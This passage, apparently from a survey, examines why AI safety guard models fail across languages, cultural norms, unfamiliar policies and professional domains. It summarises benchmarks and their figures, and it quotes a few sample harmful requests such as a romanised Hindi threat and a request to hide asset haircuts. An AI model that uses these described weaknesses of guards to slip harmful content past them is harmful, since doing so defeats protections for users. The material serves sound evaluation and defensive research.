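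Romanised writing causes a similar problem. A Hindi speaker might type "main tumhe maar dalunga" ("I will kill you") in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. A base model that learned Hindi mostly from Devanagari receives these words as unfamiliar fragments. Spelling also varies between writers, who might type "tumhe" as "tumhein" or "tumhen", so searching for a list of known threats won't help much.

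Translation can make a harmful request harmless. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali requests in the MultiJail benchmark. Of 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems. One turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned "roofie a drink" into "steal a drink". A classifier that correctly passes the question about warming a car is scored as having missed a harmful request. If the same mistake occurs in training data, the classifier learns to treat a harmless question as harmful.

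### Ten African languages in UbuntuGuard

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested whether guard models can apply locally relevant rules in ten African languages. They started from requests that 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written to provoke bad answers from chatbots. One request concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. The researchers turned the requests into a test in three steps:

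1. GPT-5 received the request, its country and its topic, and wrote a policy of five to eight rules for the chatbot.
2. Two other language models wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot. In one version the chatbot followed the policy, and in the other it broke at least one rule.
3. Google Translate translated the policies and conversations into the African languages.

The guard had to decide whether the chatbot had broken the policy. The researchers tested 15 models under three conditions, and the table gives F1 for nine of them.

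| Model | All English | Local conversation, English policy | Both local |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| CultureGuard | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DynaGuard | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
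| PolyGuard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard lost 12 points when the conversation was in an African language and another 7 when the policy was too. Eleven of the 15 models did better with an English policy than with one in the local language. Operators of such guards should therefore probably keep the policy in English, even if users write in Hausa or Zulu.

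English policies may have worked better partly because the policies in other languages were poorly translated. Google Translate did worse on the policies than on the conversations. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, the Igbo conversations averaged 92 and the Igbo policies averaged 43. The researchers removed the worst translations before testing, but the remaining policies may still have been harder to follow than the English originals.

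Larger models did not always perform better. When everything was in the local language, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 26 points below the 20-billion-parameter version. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the larger model too dependent on English patterns. This can't be the whole explanation, because the general model of the same size, without that training, also lost 16 points when the policy's language changed.

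PolyGuard's scores hardly changed across the three conditions but were low in all of them. Each request produced one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it, so a guard that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of about 0.67. PolyGuard scored below that even in English.

PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 all work from fixed categories, so their low scores don't necessarily mean that they are poor at detecting harm. For example, a chatbot can break a policy of always recommending a local clinic without saying anything that Llama Guard would classify as dangerous. The three models' English scores therefore mostly reflect a mismatch between the policies and their own categories. Qwen3Guard wasn't designed to follow a supplied policy, but the policy text seems to have influenced it, because its F1 rose by 12 points when only the policy's language changed.

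#### How far to trust the numbers

UbuntuGuard tests models on machine-translated conversations, which may differ from what people in Ghana or Malawi write. Language models wrote the policies and the conversations, and general models scored up to 0.99 in English, so the violations were probably easier to spot than real ones.

The researchers kept only translations that scored above 70 on the automatic scale. They chose this threshold after four volunteers, who spoke Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, each checked 20 examples, and then applied it to the other languages without a similar check. They excluded an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because nearly all its translations scored close to zero. The test therefore leaves out text that Google Translate handles badly, and guards may well do worse on that text.

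The test sets range from 39 examples in Nyanja to 435 in Swahili. When both the policy and the conversation were in the local language, the error rate was 44 per cent in Nyanja and 24 per cent in Swahili. For a single guard, an error rate of 44 per cent on 39 examples has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The results are good evidence that most guards do worse in these languages than in English, but much weaker evidence of how the languages rank against each other.

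### Models that are weaker in English

The chatbots themselves show a less consistent pattern in whether they refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 requests in MultiJail ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

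In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Configurations of the same model tend to behave alike, so it is fairer to count each model once, which gives six models out of 16. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of requests in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali.

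#### Separating the causes

An unsafe answer in Swahili could mean that the model is generally unsafe, that the request is hard to refuse in any language, or that something goes wrong in Swahili. To separate these causes, the researchers used an item response model, a type of statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the chatbots take the test, and a safe refusal counts as a correct answer:

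P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns the result into a probability. The other symbols mean:

- θ_j is the general safety of model j.
- δ_jL is how much safer or less safe the model is in language L than in English.
- β_i is how hard request i is to refuse in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty that language L adds to every request.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language.
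- α_i is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so a model with θ = 0.9 has a σ(2 × 0.9), or 86 per cent, probability of answering safely a request with β = 0 and α = 2. If the model is slightly less safe in Swahili (δ = −0.2) and the language adds a little difficulty (γ = 0.1), the probability falls to σ(2 × 0.6), or 77 per cent. If the Swahili version of this request is also unusually hard to refuse (τ = 0.3), the probability falls to 65 per cent.

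Without further assumptions, the researchers couldn't tell a higher γ from a higher τ for every request. They therefore picked 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and kept their τ close to zero. For the other requests, they assumed that most values of τ were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

#### What the model found

Grok and DeepSeek were generally safer outside English, while GPT and Claude were generally safer in English. The language-specific difficulty of individual requests (τ) mattered most in the two languages with the least training data, Javanese and Swahili. In Javanese, 44 per cent of the other 275 requests had a τ larger than the general effect of the language, compared with 34 per cent in Swahili and between 17 and 27 per cent in the remaining seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons were especially likely to have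 a high τ.

Translation quality accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, although several of the worst mistranslations were among the requests with the most extreme values. In 12 of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to a US social security number.

These results are compatible with UbuntuGuard's because the two studies measure different things. MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses more of everything in Bengali looks safer in Bengali. UbuntuGuard also includes harmless conversations, so false alarms lower a guard's F1. Zhang and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that Grok looked safer because it didn't understand the requests, since only 2.2 per cent of its answers showed signs of this.

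A chatbot and its guard model can therefore be weak in different languages. An operator who finds that a chatbot reliably refuses harmful requests in Bengali still has to test the guard in Bengali, and vice versa.

### Translating the input first

Developers have tried translating every message into English, training on translated data, and training on a few languages chosen to represent the rest. The table gives a result for each approach. The tests differ, so results are best compared within each row, between English and other languages.

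| Approach | System | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the input into English | X-Guard | 97% accuracy | 70% accuracy over 132 languages |
| Train on translated data | PolyGuard | F1 of 0.94 | F1 of 0.86 on multilingual MultiJail |
| Train on 13 languages chosen by cluster | CREST | F1 of 0.86 | F1 of 0.85 over 11 languages absent from training |

X-Guard detects the language of a message, translates it into English if necessary, and passes the result to an English classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested it on 500 chatbot answers, which they translated into 132 languages with Google's translation service. Because the classifier and the underlying texts stayed the same, the 27-point fall must come almost entirely from translating the answers out of English and back. Real messages need only one translation, which should reduce the loss, but they also contain more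 slang and spelling mistakes, which could increase it.

X-Guard translates with an older model, mBART-50, which the researchers fine-tuned on harmful text because they suspected its original training data contained little of it. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning raised the score from 23 to 40 in languages mBART-50 already supported, and from 4 to 19 in other languages, which is still poor.

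*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested classifiers on texts that people had originally written in 17 languages. It compared the best combination of a translator and an English classifier with the best classifier that works directly in each language. Translating first gave a higher ROC-AUC (guessing gives 0.5) in 13 of the 16 languages for which the researchers had a classifier that had not trained on the same dataset. It raised the score from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish.

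Four of those 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean very little because both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The texts came from the same dataset as the Hindi texts, on which both approaches also scored below 0.5, so a problem with the dataset or its labels seems more likely than a separate failure in each language. Translation also had an advantage because the researchers chose the best of many combinations after seeing the results. Still, it won in 12 of 16 languages when they used the same classifier for both approaches.

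Translating text before classifying it beat using a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test in only three of seven languages. An operator with labelled local data should therefore try training on it before relying on translation.

The Meta researchers also found that translation helped less in languages with less web text and worse translators, and these languages have the fewest alternatives. But translators have improved since then. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language models, average translation scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest models to 0.51 for recent ones, and the best reach about 0.74. The figures for X-Guard and the Meta study therefore probably understate how well translating first would work today.

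Language models can also refuse to translate toxic text. The classifier then receives the refusal instead of the abuse and may well let the message through. In the Meta study, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. An operator could also send the original message to a human moderator when the model refuses to translate it.

### Training on translated data

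A classifier trained on many languages avoids the delay and cost of translating every message. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an existing dataset and kept the labels of the English originals. The rest were real conversations between people and chatbots.

Labels can safely be reused for translated examples only if translation preserves the harm. To check this, the researchers had people label 50 examples per language in both English and translation. The majority labels for the two versions agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Individual annotators agreed with each other much less, with an alpha of 0.46, so uncertainty about what counts as harmful was a bigger problem than translation.

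They also trained versions of PolyGuard on each type of data alone. The results for the version based on Qwen2.5 were:

| Training data | F1 on PolyGuard's own translated test | F1 on other multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Real conversations only | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Translated training data raised PolyGuard's score by 20 points on its own benchmark, which is made of similar translations, but made no difference on tests from other sources. On those tests, training on 0.43 million real conversations worked as well as training on 1.47 million translations. The benchmark results therefore probably overstate how much translated data would help with real users.

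NVIDIA's nine-language guard model uses a more careful version of the same approach. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) first had a language model replace names, foods, festivals and similar details in the English examples with local ones, then translated the examples and filtered out bad translations. One filter translates each example back into English, runs an English guard model on both the original and the result, and drops the example from the training data if the two labels differ. This would catch "warm a car" if the guard labeled it safe, but it also discards good examples when the guard mislabels one of the two versions.

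Across eight multilingual tests, Llama Guard 4 averaged 58 out of 100, Llama Guard 3 averaged 64 and PolyGuard averaged 83. The final NVIDIA model scored about one point higher than PolyGuard with roughly a fifth of the training data. Replacing the cultural details added about one point to its score.

Joshi and colleagues report that their model also works well in languages absent from its training data, but the ones they tested, such as Italian, Korean and Finnish, have plenty of text on the web. UbuntuGuard tested a model from the same project, listed as CultureGuard, and its F1 fell from 0.87 in English to 0.67 when everything was in an African language. Good results in languages like Finnish are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work in languages with less text online, such as Ewe.

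### Training on a few well-chosen languages

Bansal and Mishra chose 13 training languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Swahili and Finnish, by taking one or two with relatively plentiful data from each of their eight clusters. They then translated about 30,000 English training examples into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on the examples in all 13 languages. The resulting classifier, CREST, is meant to work in 100 languages. Its larger version has about half a billion parameters, far fewer than most guard models.

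The table compares the classifier's F1 in English and in some of the 11 low-resource languages that the researchers left out of training. Aegis 2.0, one of the six tests, comes from the same dataset as the training examples.

| Language | Average over six tests | Aegis 2.0 only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Slovenian | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Javanese | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Hausa | 0.84 | 0.78 |
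| Icelandic | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| All 11 low-resource languages | 0.85 | 0.81 |

An average loss of less than two points is impressive for a small classifier, but some of the six tests, including StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests, so flagging too much doesn't lower a classifier's score on them. On Aegis 2.0, which contains both safe and unsafe examples, the average loss was 4 points, with a loss of 7 in Icelandic and Hausa.

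All the non-English tests in the table are machine translations, like the training data. On IndicSafe, a dataset of native text in Indian languages, CREST scored 0.82. On an English translation of the same dataset, CREST scored 0.85 and PolyGuard scored 0.91. For these languages, translating the text into English and using a stronger guard would have worked better than running CREST on the original. CREST is much smaller and needs no translator, so it may still be the better choice on a phone or where speed matters.

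CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test of sensitivity to local cultures. Its larger version scored 0.57, while WalledGuard, which supports only English, scored 0.67. CREST's low score was therefore probably due more to the cultural norms than to the language.

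## Different norms and policies change the right label

The main remedies in the previous section, better translation and stronger base models, do not help with concept shift, because the classifier has learned a different rule from the one people in the target setting apply.

Suppose people in two countries disagree about the correct label for 20 per cent of posts. A classifier that receives only the text gives each of these posts one label, which is wrong in one of the countries. If each country sends the same number of posts, the classifier's overall error rate cannot fall below 10 per cent. To do well in both, it needs the country or the applicable rule as an input, along with the text.

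### Southeast Asian requests in two languages

Language and norms usually change together, which makes it hard to measure their effects separately. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, dealt with this by pairing requests in English with the same requests in a local language. They covered seven countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The benchmark has three sets of requests:

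- **General requests** come from existing English safety tests. Google's software translated them, and fluent speakers then edited the translations.
- **Requests on local topics** mention things like festivals, landmarks and public figures. Local annotators wrote a safe and a harmful request about each subject.
- **Content-generation requests** start from lists of things that people in each country should not do. They ask a chatbot to encourage these things, explain how to do them, or present them as acceptable. Four annotators labelled each one by local standards.

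The table gives the average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over 24 guard models, general language models and moderation services.

| Requests | Share harmful | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| Local topics | 50% | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Content generation | 22% | 51.7 | 46.1 |

Switching to a local language lowers scores by 5 to 6 points in every row. Moving from general to content-generation requests lowers them by about 36 points, both in English and in the local languages. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that current guards lack an understanding of regional taboos.

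The lower share of harmful requests is a simpler explanation for much of the 36-point loss. The average precision of random scores equals that share, so chance level also drops 36 points, from 58 to 22. A good classifier loses less than a random one when harm becomes rarer, but it still loses a lot. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an average precision of 88 when 58 per cent of requests are harmful. With 22 per cent harmful, the same curves give about 64, so prior shift alone would account for around 24 of the 36 points.

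Most of the rest seems to come from requests labelled "sensitive". Annotators used this label for content that might upset some people without being harmful, and Tasawong and colleagues also applied it whenever no label had a majority. About half of the content-generation requests are sensitive. The researchers counted sensitive requests as safe, because a chatbot can answer them carefully, but counted sensitive replies as harmful.

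Leaving out the sensitive requests raises average precision on English content-generation requests from 51 to 80 across the 22 models with results for both sets. The same models average 87 on general requests. Of the remaining local requests, 47 per cent are harmful, which is still a lower share than in the general set and could explain much of the 7-point gap. The models therefore seem to separate clearly harmful local requests from clearly safe ones nearly as well as they do with general requests. They have much more trouble with requests that local people disagree about.

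Some of the labels would be hard for an outsider to predict. Annotators from Myanmar accepted a request for a newsletter telling people they may touch Buddhist monks without permission, but considered it harmful to ask for a blog post arguing that criticism of Buddhism is acceptable. Llama Guard 3 gave the opposite label in both cases.

Llama Guard 3 also did worse than the ordinary Llama model it was built from on English content-generation requests, scoring 57 to 60, though it was 4 points ahead on general requests. Without the sensitive items, it led 90 to 87. Safety fine-tuning had apparently taught it to give many sensitive requests high harm scores, which would be correct under a stricter rule than the one Tasawong and colleagues chose.

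One simple remedy is to tell the model which country's norms to consider. The researchers tried this with three general language models on the content-generation requests. SEA-LION, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra training on Southeast Asian text, gained 3.5 points in English and 7.3 in the local languages. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. The researchers think the instruction helps only models that have learned enough about the region. This is plausible, but they did not try it on ordinary Gemma 3, so something else about Gemma might explain the gain.

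### Whose judgement the labels record

Norms also differ within a country, and a classifier learns those of the people who labelled its data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

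In one experiment, annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably written in were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The words were the same, so the label depended partly on what the annotator knew about the speaker. A toxicity classifier usually doesn't get this information. It can only learn that certain words and spellings tend to be labeled "offensive", and it then applies this association to people who use them in ordinary conversation.

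Labels can also differ between countries that share a language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) introduces CREHate, a set of English posts, each labelled by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56 per cent of the posts, and those from the two countries that differed most conflicted on 26 per cent. By the reasoning at the start of this section, a classifier that received only the text and served those two countries equally would mislabel at least 13 per cent of these posts. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, since each country's label comes from a small group of annotators.

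On average, only about 5 per cent of the labels were "I don't know". Annotators gave this answer more often on posts that divided annotators from the same country, and least often on posts that everyone considered hateful. They also tended to give it less often on posts from their own country. Unfamiliar references therefore explain some of the disagreement, but most of it is between people who gave an answer.

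Even labels from local people reflect the views of only part of the population. All 50 annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench were students at leading universities in the region who had passed an English test, and only three spoke Filipino. Older people, or people who speak no English, might have chosen different labels, particularly on religion and the monarchy. Tasawong and colleagues report that some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others considered it unsafe.

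### One written standard or a record of disagreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways to handle such disagreement. In **prescriptive annotation**, annotators apply a single written standard whether or not they agree with it. In **descriptive annotation**, researchers ask annotators for their own views and keep the differences, so that a classifier can learn to predict the distribution of opinions.

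The main argument for a single standard is that a guardrail must either block a message or let it through, and users can only know what to expect if the operator follows a rule they can read. Moderators can also check decisions against a written rule. If two annotators disagree, at least one has made a mistake or the rule has a gap that its author can fill.

No rule covers every case, so annotators fill the gaps with their own norms. Annotators told to flag "offensive" tweets must each decide what is offensive, so tweets in a dialect can be mislabeled even when everyone follows the same instructions. Whoever writes the standard also has to choose whose norms to adopt, and a single written standard can make that choice look more neutral than it is.

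The case for recording disagreement is strongest when the people who know most about an insult are in the minority. Suppose ten people label a post that mocks a small religious group, and two of them belong to the group. Both members flag the post as hateful, but only two of the other eight do, so the majority label is "harmless". A classifier trained on the majority label learns to pass such posts. One trained on individual labels, with information about the annotators, could instead predict that 40 per cent of people overall would flag the post but that nearly everyone in the group would.

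This requires more annotators per text and personal information about each annotator. Careless labels are hard to distinguish from sincere disagreement, and predictions for small groups rest on labels from very few people. Someone still has to decide which group's opinion counts. An operator might reasonably refuse to block arguments for the freedom to criticise a religion, even in a country where most annotators would call them harmful.

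A single standard seems clearly better for requests such as bomb-making instructions, because few people would want the label to depend on local opinion. For insults, religion and politics, records of disagreement are probably most useful while the operator is still writing the standard, because they show which cases to settle. The operator then needs a classifier that follows the standard it is given.

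### Guard models under an unfamiliar policy

A guard model may not use the written policy it is given. Liu and colleagues compared how unfamiliar policies affected five guard models and the general language models they were built from. In the example from the first section, an unfamiliar policy hurt Llama Guard 3's performance more than its base model's.

The familiar policy in their test had 12 common categories, such as violence, harassment and threats. The unfamiliar one had eight categories for a financial-services company, including disclosure of confidential information and lack of impartiality. In both cases, the prompt defined the categories. The table gives F1 for classifying requests as safe or unsafe.

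| Guard model | Guard: familiar | Guard: unfamiliar | Base: familiar | Base: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Each guard and its base model took the same two tests, so subtracting one loss from the other roughly removes the effect of harder requests. What remains is an estimate of the damage done by safety fine-tuning. For the larger Llama Guard, it is 10 points:

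extra loss = (0.77 − 0.65) − (0.83 − 0.81) = 0.10

By the same calculation, the extra loss was 18 points for the smaller ShieldGemma, 10 for the larger one and 5 for Granite Guardian.

The smaller Llama Guard is an exception, since its F1 fell by 3 points less than its base model's. The base model flagged 98 per cent of unsafe requests in both tests, along with most of the safe ones, so its F1 fell mainly because the financial test has a smaller share of unsafe requests. Comparing a guard with its base model therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of that share. The prompt formats also differed, because Liu and colleagues ran each guard with its developers' template.

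The guards' mistakes are further evidence that they rely on the categories they learned in training. The larger Llama Guard missed 63 per cent of violations of the impartiality rule and 61 per cent of those involving confidential information. It missed only 23 per cent of violations involving personal data, which its original policy also covers. Its base model missed 39, 30 and 13 per cent respectively.

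Granite Guardian held up best, possibly because IBM trained it to look for an unusually wide range of risks, which may have made it less dependent on any one list of risks. It also checks each category separately, but so does ShieldGemma, so separate checks are not enough to make a guard follow a new policy. Even Granite Guardian went from 2 points above its base model under the familiar policy to 3 points below it on the financial requests.

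### Training on altered policies

If every training example comes with the same policy, a model can reach a perfect training score by judging the text alone and ignoring the policy. The training data doesn't penalise this, so the problem may only show up when an operator supplies a different policy. As *SingGuard* notes, putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee a new judgement.

Policy perturbation is meant to remove this shortcut. During training, the same text appears under different policies, sometimes with different correct labels. A model that ignores the policy has to give the text the same score each time, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. Liu and colleagues alter the policies in two ways:

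1. **Deleting categories.** They remove between one and five of the 12 categories at random and renumber the rest. If a request is unsafe, they keep at least one category that it violates. The safe or unsafe label stays the same, but the number of the violated category may change, so the model has to use the list to name it correctly.
2. **Editing definitions.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a request labelled safe and rewrites a definition, or adds a new category, so that the request becomes unsafe. For example, "Do you think it would be fine for humans to eat any animal?" is safe under the original policy but unsafe once the policy includes a category on the ethical treatment of animals. If the request is completely harmless, Claude leaves the policy alone.

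They made one altered copy of each of their 24,096 training examples, 16,344 by deletion and 7,752 by editing. They then fine-tuned two small language models on both the originals and the copies, and compared them with versions trained only on the originals. The table again gives F1.

| Model and training | Familiar policy | Unfamiliar policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B), no safety training | 0.72 | 0.54 |
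| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| With altered policies | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), no safety training | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| With altered policies | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Gemma's F1 under the unfamiliar policy from 0.81 to 0.75. Training with altered policies raised it to 0.80, still slightly below its score before any safety training, and Gemma kept its 5-point gain under the familiar policy. Llama improved much more, but it started as a poor classifier that flagged nearly everything, and ordinary fine-tuning had already helped it.

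The difference was larger when the models also had to name the violated category. Under the financial policy, Llama's F1 on this task was 0.19 before fine-tuning, 0.02 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after fine-tuning with altered policies. The model with ordinary fine-tuning had scored 0.80 under the familiar policy, so it had learned that policy's categories well but could hardly apply a different set.

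Deletion and editing worked best together. On the financial requests, deletion alone gave the Llama model an F1 of 0.77. Editing alone gave 0.67, because the model flagged every unsafe request but half of the requests it flagged were safe. Every edit turned a safe request into an unsafe one, so the model may have learned that an unusual policy means "unsafe". Training on exact duplicates of the original examples also gave 0.67, so the gain from altered policies doesn't come from having more training data.

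However, fine-tuning made Gemma worse at detecting the requests in Do-Not-Answer, a set that chatbots should refuse. It caught 74 per cent before fine-tuning, 64 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 57 per cent after fine-tuning with altered policies. Liu and colleagues also used 800 of the financial examples to guide development, though not to train the models, so the financial policy wasn't entirely new to the developers.

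The researchers also tested the models on medical requests and on requests that break laws or company rules. With altered policies, the Llama model caught 99 per cent of the medical requests and 77 per cent of the others, compared with 94 and 60 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But all the requests in both tests are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. Before any safety training, the Llama model caught 95 and 90 per cent, mostly because it flagged so much.

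#### From unsafe to safe

Liu and colleagues didn't try to turn unsafe requests into safe ones, because a request may break several rules and a language model could easily overlook one of them. But operators also need some unsafe requests to count as safe, for instance when a security company wants to allow questions about malware that a general chatbot would refuse.

*LPG* (2026), a paper on another guard model that takes a policy as input, describes a simple way to do it. For 30 per cent of unsafe examples, the researchers removed every rule that the text broke from the policy and changed the label to safe. This works only if the dataset lists every violated rule. SingGuard's developers also narrowed individual rules until an unsafe text no longer broke them. They relabelled the text under each altered policy and checked that the label matched the policy before using the example in training.

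Gains from training on written policies can transfer poorly too. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to a small guard model's training data raised its score on PolicyGuardBench from 64.8 to 70.3. The added policies came from that benchmark's training data and covered the same areas as its test. The gains were much smaller on two other benchmarks, ATBench and DynaBench.

Image filters trained under one level of strictness can also fail under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) wrote five policies of graded strictness and trained a model under each one. After ordinary fine-tuning on the policy at one end of the scale, the model labelled every image safe and scored zero under all the other policies. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of having the model imitate examples, reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

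An operator with one stable policy may not need a guard that can follow any policy. According to *BARRED* (2026), guards that take a policy at the time of use are less accurate than models fine-tuned for a specific task, and they have to be much larger to reason about arbitrary rules. Such guards are most useful to operators that have many policies or change them often.

### Finance, medicine and law

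Professional settings change both the vocabulary and the rules. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations." In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help misleading people about that risk. A guard that has not learned this meaning may pass the request. This is covariate shift, because anyone who understood the term would probably agree on the label.

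Other labels in their dataset depend on professional norms. One harmful request concerns jury selection, a normal part of a lawyer's work, but its aim is to exclude jurors with diverse viewpoints. In another, the user asks for a minimal process for arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome with different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. Choi and colleagues note that this is not always illegal but may break the bookmakers' terms. A betting company and the operator of a general chatbot could reasonably label this request differently.

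For the dataset, GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, and three other language models labelled the results. The test set has 2,275 items, and the table gives F1 on its requests.

| Classifier | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
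| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| WildGuard | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| ExpGuard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The comment filters caught almost nothing, just as they had missed most of the polite harmful requests in ToxicChat. ShieldGemma scored only 0.02 in finance, although it reached 0.70 on the financial requests in Liu and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues gave it definitions of the financial risks. ShieldGemma's own four categories cover sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate, and leave out most financial misconduct.

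Choi and colleagues built ExpGuard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model on general safety data and about 20,000 examples from the three professions. When they removed the professional examples, the model's overall F1 on requests fell from 0.93 to 0.85, still about as high as WildGuard's. Its F1 on replies fell only from 0.927 to 0.920. Broad safety training therefore accounts for most of ExpGuard's performance, and specialist data mainly helps it recognise harmful requests.

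The 8-point gain on requests may be inflated, because the training and test examples came from the same process and ExpGuard could have learned patterns specific to it. GPT-4o wrote the harmful requests to fit risky scenarios, whereas the harmless ones were Wikipedia articles turned into instructions, so a classifier might tell some of them apart by style. Experts checked only the financial labels. They were co-authors with banking experience, and they agreed closely with the language models, with a kappa of 0.89 for requests. The paper treats this agreement as support for the medical and legal labels too, but models that label banking requests accurately could still mislabel a question about a drug dose.

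Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, started from real policies instead of technical terms. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard model in the previous section.) They collected more than 150 documents, including platform rules, company codes of conduct and professional guidance, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote a text that broke each rule and a similar text that followed it. Here are the F1 scores of three guards in some of the areas covered:

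| Area | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | WildGuard | Granite Guardian (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Online communities | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Law | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Human resources, service companies | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Code generation | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The three guards perform nearly equally on cybersecurity but very differently on human resources, where Llama Guard 3 caught only 18 per cent of violations. Kang and colleagues suggest that IBM concentrated Granite Guardian's training on regulated business content. This fits the model's small loss under Liu and colleagues' financial policy, although they tested a larger version.

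Scores for the same profession also vary between tests. Llama Guard 3's F1 in finance was 0.50 on Kang and colleagues' benchmark, 0.65 on Liu and colleagues' and 0.74 on Choi and colleagues'. The tests use different requests and define financial harm differently, so a bank cannot rely on a published finance score to predict how well a guard will apply the bank's own rules.

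## Rare harms, fixed cut-offs and misplaced confidence

A guard model can do well on a test of a bank's own rules and still raise mostly false alarms in use, because customers break those rules far less often than the test examples do. This is called prior shift, and its effect on precision is simple to calculate.

### Precision when harm is rare

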